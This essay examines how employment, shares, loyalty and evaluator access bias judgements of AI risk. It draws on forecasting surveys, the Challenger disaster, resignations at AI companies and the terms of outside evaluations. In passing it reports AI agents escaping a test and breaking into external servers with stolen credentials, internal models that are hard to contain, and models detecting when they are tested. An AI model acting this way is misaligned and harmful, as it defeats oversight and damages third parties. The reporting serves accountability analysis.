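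Sacher and colleagues favour an explanation based on experience. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The groups therefore seem to have similar theories of how automation affects jobs but different beliefs about how much automation to expect. Of the differences that fed into the growth forecasts, beliefs about how much time AI saves mattered most. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public.

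Anthropic's staff have unusual experience of AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken half the working week. People in that position have good reason to expect more from AI than occasional chatbot users do.

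But people choose how much experience they get with AI, and enthusiasts are more likely to join an AI company and use its tools heavily. Anthropic's staff also estimated their own time savings, which METR has found people struggle to do accurately. An employee who believes in the company's mission might sincerely overestimate how much time its product saves. Employees may also have hesitated to sound sceptical in a survey run by their employer. It would be better to compare them with programmers at other companies who use the same models equally heavily. If both groups gave the same forecasts, working for Anthropic would explain little about its staff's views.

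### Whose forecasts were right

Forecasts about AI progress can be checked much sooner than forecasts about catastrophe. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic about progress. AI experts had underestimated it, and the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) had underestimated it most. For instance, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

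Todd also underestimated AI progress, despite being more bullish than most. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

The researchers who answered Grace's 2023 survey made a similar mistake. They estimated that AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than three years after the survey. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

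These results count against the assumption that a developer's staff are the least reliable judges of AI. Staff had the most to gain from optimism, but they judged recent progress more accurately than outsiders with no stake. They overestimated it slightly, as self-serving bias would predict, while the outsiders underestimated it by more.

However, 18 months of rapid progress is a narrow test. Revenue, benchmark scores and mathematical discoveries rose together partly because the same models caused all three. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look wise in such a period. Company leaders could also see unreleased models and decide when to release them, so their forecasts partly described their own plans. Their better record may come from this information rather than from better judgement.

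Longer forecasts remain untested. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. In Todd's comparison, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, but here they gave a slightly earlier date, so a group that underestimates progress over 18 months need not have the longest timelines.

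Anthropic's staff sound far more optimistic than this panel, partly because the two groups were answering different questions. An employee can expect AI to do most of their own job at a software company by 2030 without expecting it to outperform lawyers, architects and every other profession. Even similar-sounding questions can produce very different dates. Grace's respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2116.

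### Confidence in progress and confidence in safety

Being right about the speed of progress does not make someone right about its dangers. If only very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, the chance of one by 2030 is

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe if AI is very capable).

Confidence in progress concerns the chance of very capable AI, while confidence in safety depends on both that chance and the danger such AI would pose. An optimistic engineer who puts the chance of very capable AI at 90% and the danger at 2% arrives at a risk of 1.8%. A worried safety researcher who agrees about progress but puts the danger at 10% arrives at 9%. A sceptic who agrees with the safety researcher about the danger, but sees only a 40% chance of very capable AI, arrives at 4%.

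The same combinations appear in the surveys. The safety researchers in Field's survey were the most likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI and the least likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Much of the public expects slower progress than Anthropic's staff do but is still worried about safety. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, which surveys public opinion, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the public is increasingly afraid that AI is uncontrollable, while AI experts are far more optimistic.

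People can also be hopeful and worried at once. In Grace's survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance.

The 91% figure for Anthropic's staff therefore doesn't show that they think their models are safe. If anything, people who expect AI to make Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 have more reason to worry about what else it could do by then.

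A job might even push someone's beliefs about AI's capability and its danger in opposite directions. Suppose that after joining a developer, someone raises their chance of very capable AI from 40% to 90% because they have seen better models, and lowers their chance of catastrophe given such AI from 10% to 4.4% because they trust their new colleagues. Their overall estimate of the risk stays at about 4%, so a survey that measured only that estimate would miss both changes. Surveys of assessors should therefore measure the two beliefs separately.

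### Following people through job changes

All these surveys compare different people at one point in time. Adjusting for age, field and experience would only partly correct for selection, because the most important difference may be how worried people were before they applied for their jobs.

Researchers could do better by questioning the same people before and after they change jobs. They would recruit a large group from developers, evaluators, universities and governments, ask them every few months for probability estimates about AI, and wait for some to change jobs. They could use the answers of those who stayed to measure how opinions were changing anyway.

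Suppose that people who move from evaluators to developers lower their average estimate of some risk from 8% to 5%, while those who stay at evaluators go from 8% to 7%. The estimated effect of moving is

(5 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −2 percentage points.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes any fixed difference between movers and stayers, such as a cautious temperament, but not a difference that was already growing. Someone who is gradually becoming less worried about AI may join a developer for that reason, and would have continued to become less worried without moving. Surveying both groups several times before the move would show whether their opinions were already diverging.

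The movers would also learn new facts, but they acquire information and loyalty at different times.

| When the person answers | Stake in the employer | Inside information |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | None | None |
| After accepting the job, before the first day | Some | Little or none |
| After a year in the job | Strong | Extensive |
| A year after leaving | Weaker | Extensive but ageing |

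People who have accepted a job at an AI developer but not yet started expect a salary and perhaps shares, and have told friends and family about their decision, but they haven't seen the company's internal data. If they become more confident in the company's safety before they start, inside information is unlikely to be the cause. Researchers could also study people who leave, since they lose the salary but keep most of what they know. Departures would be harder to interpret, however, because many people keep their shares and some leave because their opinions have changed.

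At each stage, participants could also assess a short safety file on an unnamed model's test results, labelled with a randomly chosen developer's name. If Anthropic's new employees became more lenient towards a file labelled "Anthropic" but not towards the same file labelled "Google", general knowledge gained at work would not explain the change. The file would need to describe tests run by an outside laboratory, because employees might have learned that Anthropic's own tests are unusually reliable. As in the debating experiments, participants should answer privately and earn more for accuracy.

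Such a study would need about 250 movers and 250 stayers, each questioned once, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the debaters' 0.25 standard deviations at the usual level of significance. Questioning everyone before and after would reduce this to about 150 in each group, if people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.7. METR is too small to supply that many movers, but the largest developers together could. Anthropic has already surveyed over a thousand of its staff about AI and tracked individual employees' output over time. It could let a university ask new recruits for their estimates before their first day and withhold the individual answers from the company.

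## Safety staff and managers who disagree inside one organisation

A survey average for a company can hide very large disagreements among its staff. At NASA, managers' and engineers' estimates of the same danger differed by a factor of a thousand. The estimates became public after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died.

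### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

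The record of earlier rocket flights supported the engineers. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that very careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. They wrote that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

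Before the accident, the shuttle had flown too few times to show whether the engineers' estimate of one loss in 100 flights or the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 was more accurate. It had flown 24 times without a loss, which had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and a 99.98% chance if the managers were. That favoured the managers' estimate by odds of only 1.27 to 1. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two had been lost in 135 flights. The expected number of losses was 1.35 under the engineers' estimate, while the chance of two or more was about one in a million under the managers'.

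Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

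Feynman thought undiscovered faults alone made the risk at least 1 in 500. The manufacturer's engineers put the risk about 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did, so engineering training did not guarantee a high estimate. The estimates fall in the order a role effect would produce, since the people with the most invested in the engines were the most confident. However, Feynman spoke to the Rocketdyne engineers and the independent adviser informally, and they also differed in what they knew.

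Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have knowingly exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because communication was so poor that they lacked information their engineers had. Neither explanation requires that being a manager changes how someone reads evidence. Evidence for that would be a manager who had heard everything the engineers had to say and still sincerely disagreed.

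### The night before the launch

Robert Lund was vice president of engineering at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from leaking out between the segments of each booster, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the O-rings would seal too slowly in the cold. In the coldest previous launch, the seal temperature was 53°F (12°C), and soot blew past a seal. The forecast for Challenger's launch was below freezing.

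*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes a telephone conference held the evening before the launch. Robert Lund, vice president of engineering at the contractor Morton Thiokol, presented his engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against a launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then recommended launching.

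Lund changed his recommendation within an evening, on the same evidence, after he went from thinking as an engineer to thinking as a manager. He testified that "the roles kind of switched" on the burden of proof. Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night, he said, the company was trying to prove that they would fail, and it couldn't.

Suppose Lund thought there was a 10% chance that the seals would fail. He might refuse a launch at any risk above 1% if he had to be convinced that it was safe, but approve it at any risk below 50% if he had to be convinced that it was unsafe. He could therefore have reversed his advice while still believing that the risk was 10%. Whoever decides which side has to prove its case can change a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. AI developers face the same choice when a test of a model is inconclusive.

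The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Mason testified that NASA's criticism had made little difference to his thinking. He may have been right, but his denial is weak evidence because so many people in the experiments on litigants and accountants failed to notice their own bias.

### How damage came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study the Challenger disaster as a case of misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she saw "amoral, calculating managers" in the commission's report, but the original documents changed her mind. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she argues that the managers' supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. Over nearly ten years, engineers and managers had together learned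 to accept a fault that the design did not allow. She calls this the normalisation of deviance.

The people responsible for the boosters came to accept damage one flight at a time. When a booster came back damaged, they treated the damage as a new risk. They looked for a local cause, fixed it, ran tests, and calculated that the boosters could tolerate that much damage. Then they recommended flying again. Most of the following flights showed no damage, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When damage did return, they judged it against what they had already accepted instead of against the original design.

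Feynman describes a flight on which hot gas eroded an O-ring a third of its radius deep. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. But the designers had intended no erosion. Feynman compared the case to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry easily. Such a bridge has no safety factor left, even though it is still standing.

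Senior officials were unlikely to notice the trend because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they relied on each group's own account of the parts it worked on. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because an ordinary division of labour hid the problem without anyone having to conceal it. The commission found a worse failure of communication on the night before the launch. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known that Thiokol's engineers objected.

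According to Vaughan, years of successful flights had made the contractor's engineers more confident, as well as the managers. The engineers had recommended delaying the Challenger launch, yet all except one left the prelaunch conference expecting more damage to the boosters, not a catastrophe. Researchers who compare only managers with engineers will miss a change that has happened to both, so they also need the opinion of someone who did not take part in the earlier decisions.

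The engineers also had better evidence than they realised. After the accident, two of the commission's investigators compared temperature with damage for every launch and found a clear link. Nobody at Thiokol had made that comparison, and when NASA asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he said he couldn't. Vaughan points out that NASA's insistence on numbers made sense as a test for people who wanted to launch. But experts may have good reason to worry about untried conditions before they have data, so it was a poor way to judge the case for waiting.

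Vaughan and the commission disagree about blame more than about what happened. She accepts that pressure to keep to the schedule played a critical part, but thinks it worked mainly by shaping what engineers and managers both took for granted. Her view explains why NASA kept flying with a known fault better than it explains a reversal in half an hour. The commission attributed the reversal to a demanding customer, and that explanation seems sufficient. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports her view that replacing or punishing individuals isn't enough. Columbia broke apart on its return after foam struck its wing, and the investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger.

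Feynman praised the group that checked the shuttle's flight software, which had kept its standards high while others at NASA lowered theirs. A separate team tried to break each new version, as a hostile customer might. It had found errors late in the process only about six times, and each time the programmers traced how the error had arisen. Software is easier to test than a booster in flight, so the comparison is inexact, but the software team also treated errors as evidence against its methods, while the booster group treated damage that had not destroyed a shuttle as evidence of safety.

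### Resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also said that many executives and senior researchers speak more calmly to the press than they do in private. If he is right, outsiders who rely on AI companies' public statements will underestimate how worried the companies' leaders are.

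Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he thought, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. His resignation was therefore based on how he expected the company to behave.

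According to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but set out a plan for continuing to develop AI. The two probably disagreed about one factual question, how much one company's restraint would achieve, although paddo concludes that they never disagreed about the facts. Coxon was optimistic that American developers could agree to slow down. Someone who expects rivals to carry on regardless would have a higher decision threshold for restraint.

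David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's job resembled that of the people who write Anthropic's risk reports. His work on OpenAI's reports did not persuade him that the company was handling safety well, though arguing that a model is safe may persuade the writer, as debating seems to persuade debaters.

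*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, so the report shows serious disagreement but not how many employees hold each view.

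### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story of 9 October carried by ABC News. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

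Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate after a group of its own AI agents escaped from a test in July and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

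These accounts overlap but can't be fully reconciled. A company and its employee can sincerely disagree about whether a disclosure broke the company's rules or was part of the employee's job. Neither side has published what the researchers sent, to whom, or what their managers had authorised, so outsiders can't decide between the accounts.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals may change what other employees are willing to say. The three researchers wrote that the company's messages about their departure had weakened a culture of open disagreement. If remaining staff now share fewer doubts with evaluators, OpenAI will look more united and confident to outsiders, even if nobody there has become less worried.

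### Low risk now, high risk within a decade

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon the day after the resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also said current risks were low.

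The two statements are compatible if the danger grows as the models become more capable. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.01% in the first year and doubles every year after that. The chance is then about 5% in the tenth year and about 10% over the whole decade. Someone with these beliefs could honestly describe this year's risk as very low and still be frightened of the years ahead.

Anthropic's risk reports mostly cover existing models, while its staff worry mostly about future ones. An official verdict of "low" and an employee's 10% may therefore not reflect a disagreement between management and staff. The November Axios report is harder to explain this way because it concerned models that the companies had already built, though these were newer and stronger than the ones Hubinger was discussing in September.

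### Shares, loyalty and daily exposure to failures

A common prediction is that working at an AI company makes people more confident, because they own shares, feel loyal to colleagues and see themselves as part of a responsible company. Another is that safety work makes people less confident, because they spend their days looking at failures. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction on AI staff in a way that separates the effect of the job from differences in who takes it.

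Shares give an employee a reason to hope that the company's models are safe, and a reason to stay. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic employees must work for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. He resigned after four months and so gave his up. OpenAI dropped its own six-month wait for new staff in December 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal.

People who leave after their shares vest still profit if the company does well. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, yet he criticised it at least as harshly as he criticised Anthropic. One person's case can't show that shares have no effect, and Coxon might have been harsher without them. But the experiments on hired agents suggest that money may matter less than taking a side.

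Companies have also used shares to control what former employees say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of those who refused. After Vox reported this, OpenAI said it would never cancel vested shares, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released most former employees from it. Anthropic had included similar promises in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. Neither change lifted ordinary confidentiality rules, which OpenAI says the three researchers broke.

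Such agreements affect what people say rather than what they believe. Loyalty and identity are more likely to affect beliefs, though perhaps not beliefs about AI in general. Anthropic's staff can think that AI may kill everyone and still trust their own company more than any other. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If loyalty distorts judgement in this way, researchers should survey how staff rate their own company against its rivals. An employee's high estimate of the total danger could still be biased.

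Challenger is a counterexample to the prediction about safety work. The people who worked on the boosters saw more O-ring damage than anyone else, and they grew used to it. Repeated failures seem to reduce confidence when people treat each one as evidence that they have misunderstood the system, but can increase it when people fix the immediate problem, carry on, and no disaster follows. Coxon said it was "just a daily fact" of the work that models detect when they are being tested. He found that alarming, but a colleague could describe it in the same words and be unconcerned.

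A company could test how safety work changes researchers' views. Suppose it hired 200 researchers who were willing to join either a safety team or a team that makes models more capable, and assigned them to one at random. The two groups would have the same employer, the same kind of shares and, on average, the same initial views. If everyone gave probability estimates privately on their first day and again after six months, any gap that opened between the groups would come from the work, including the new facts and colleagues it brought. At the end, the company could give everyone the same file on an unfamiliar model to see whether the groups had also begun to interpret the same evidence differently.

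### Who resigns, and whether they should

People who resign in protest are a poor guide to what their colleagues think. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 200 are extremely worried. If 3% of the worried group and 0.1% of the others resign publicly in a year, about eight people will do so, six of them from the worried tenth of the staff. Publicity makes the sample even less representative. Coxon's thread had 169 million views, according to paddo, while few people hear about a researcher who leaves quietly or decides after some thought to stay.

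A lack of resignations would not be reassuring, because in this example 194 of the 200 extremely worried employees have stayed. They may have families to support or shares about to vest, or they may think they can do more good inside. What leavers tell outsiders can also be useful even if they are not typical of staff. For example, Coxon's statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety is more credible because it did not help his case.

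On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon's thread contains much of the reasoning that could support this advice. He argued that a private company should not start such a gamble, that agreements between developers had become more realistic, and that researchers should use the moment to demand different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway". Departures would also deprive the companies of skilled people whose presence reassures outsiders.

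Those who stay can answer that less worried people will continue the work without them. If Hubinger's view of the danger is right, Anthropic needs people who hold it, particularly when it decides whether to release a model. Bengio's advice could work if enough people followed it to slow the companies down, but if only a few of the most worried did, the companies might lose their internal critics without slowing much.

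Boisjoly and Thompson stayed and objected, but their objections did not stop the launch. William Lucas, the director of the Marshall center, testified that he would have objected too if he had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed it. The commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the officials who made the decision had known all the facts. An employee who stays to prevent a disaster therefore needs a way to reach the people who can stop it, and a manager who disagrees must not be able to block it.

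## How outside evaluators depend on the companies they assess

Unlike Thiokol's engineers, an outside evaluator can publish its objections without going through the developer's managers. But it needs the developer's permission to study unreleased models and internal records, and the developer usually sets conditions on what it may publish. METR has been unusually open about how this dependence affects its work.

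### METR's pilot with four companies

For its pilot assessment in February and March 2026, METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for access to their best internal models. It also asked for non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and how fast their AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, which decided what non-public information of its own METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on the whole industry. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after they commented, but they had no right to approve the report. Companies had held that right over some of METR's earlier evaluations.

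METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". A company could leave at any time before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. Companies could also redact or anonymize information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it left out some interesting supporting details without saying so.

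When companies can withdraw from an assessment without readers being told, the results can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose 20 of every 100 companies have a serious problem that an assessment would expose. If 10 of those 20 withdraw, along with four of the other 80, only 10 of the remaining 86 (about 12%) have a serious problem. Readers could allow for this if they knew how many companies had withdrawn. Four companies completed METR's pilot, but under its rules METR would not have told readers if a fifth had dropped out.

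METR says its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the pilot. This reliance was one reason METR offered a silent exit, and it made METR slower to contest redactions. METR also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It adds, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations."

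Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, but it becomes a bias if the evaluator holds flattering claims to a lower standard than unflattering ones. A report can then be too favorable to a company even though every sentence in it is true. Someone with access to METR's private reports could check for this bias by counting how many weak claims of each kind reached the public version.

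METR was describing its decisions about what to publish. Its relationships might also have influenced what its staff believed, but its assurance is weaker evidence about that. The hired agents and forensic experts in the experiments mostly failed to notice how much their role had influenced their judgement. METR's candour makes deliberate deception less likely, but its staff may have reported every pressure they noticed and still missed others.

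### Veto, redaction and delay

METR's right to publish has grown considerably since its first evaluations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had no right to tell outsiders what it had found. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation and asked people not to call the work an audit. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

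Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of 20 October 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on the review before Anthropic announced its new arrangement for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. They made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. But even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers who expect a veto may write a milder first draft. The lack of redactions could mean that Anthropic was tolerant or that the reviewers were cautious.

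Under the new arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, the company cannot block the six METR staff from publishing their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. They have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes.

| Arrangement | Access | Veto | Redaction | Delay |
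|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February–March 2026 | Best internal models and other non-public information | No, but a company could leave silently | Each company could redact its own information | No; one week's notice |
| METR's review of 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Yes | Any part; Anthropic removed nothing | Possible through the veto |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced 15 October 2026 | Close to an employee's, for six people | No | Certain sensitive findings | Unclear |
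| METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 | Interviews and extensive internal data | None listed | Any non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, November 2026 | Material relevant to each agreed assessment | No; evaluators publish independently | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one |

METR's assessment of 5 November shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about AI speeding up research, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that rival developers could use the confidential material to speed up their own work. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could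 not discuss.

Readers of a redacted assessment have to trust the evaluator's judgement, so bias in that judgement does more damage. The side that hired forensic experts influenced them most when the evidence was ambiguous. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and nobody outside the two organisations can check how METR interpreted it.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced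 concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

A confidential copy would largely address Anthropic's stated objection, though every extra reader makes a leak more likely. The committee would probably need technical advisers to interpret the evidence, but unlike METR, it does not rely on Anthropic's goodwill for its future work.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) allows the company to redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

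In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to embed evaluators with the same level of access as employees. Instead, each evaluator gets the access that it and OpenAI agree its assessment needs. METR, for example, will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but its agreement with OpenAI limits the first phase to that run. An evaluator with an employee's access could follow a suspicious result into other parts of the company.

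Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

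That rule is hard to enforce, because the same evidence can be both confidential and unfavourable. Suppose a company has a legitimate reason to redact any of ten findings, five favourable and five unfavourable. If it redacts four unfavourable findings and one favourable one, readers see four favourable findings and one unfavourable one. Apollo could correct this misleading balance by stating whether the redacted findings were mostly favourable or unfavourable.

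Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The restriction stops Apollo from repeating an employee's mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether its employees' criticisms are published. Employees may already be wary after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who says he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR.

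Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. An evaluator in that position can still make a model safer, but outsiders should not treat its agreement with OpenAI as an independent opinion.

### Payment

A company can influence an evaluator through payment, future access, personal relationships and careers, or shared beliefs. METR has done most to limit payment. It turns down money from developers and their staff, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. But Bot Mutiny reported that METR used free tokens from Anthropic for its November assessment, mostly to analyse data.

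METR has to please donors instead, but it is no longer short of them. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to fund 14 lines of work at that level for a year. METR could therefore survive losing most individual donors.

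Gyges argues that some of this money can still be traced to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR later split from. It also funded a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which then gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits this can't be proved.

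If the RAND grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh of the total. METR would notice losing that much but would not have to close. Such donors' interests are also unclear. As investors, they gain if Anthropic looks safe, but people who fund research on the dangers of AI presumably want to hear about those dangers.

Transluce accepts money that METR would refuse. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unconditional donations, and Transluce says it accepts no funding that would give a funder editorial control. When it last updated the policy, Transluce had done no paid evaluations, though it allows them if it discloses them.

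If a harsh evaluation by Transluce cut the value of the Anthropic employees' shares by a tenth, and they donated a tenth less as a result, Transluce would lose about 3% of its revenue. It would lose 32% if the evaluation offended them so much that they stopped giving. But many people at Anthropic are frightened of AI, and some may donate because they want stricter scrutiny of their own employer.

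Apollo Research prefers to be paid by the organisations it works for. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in established industries, and that it generally asks for a market rate. Its pay never depends on an evaluation's results. It accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on that company's evaluation.

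Outsiders can easily see a fee but would struggle to trace a donation through two charities to a shareholder. Even so, a client that pays a fixed fee can decline to hire the evaluator again, as companies do with accountants. Rules about money also leave out much of what may cause bias, since the agents in Moore's experiments took their client's side even when their pay did not depend on their advice.

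### Future access

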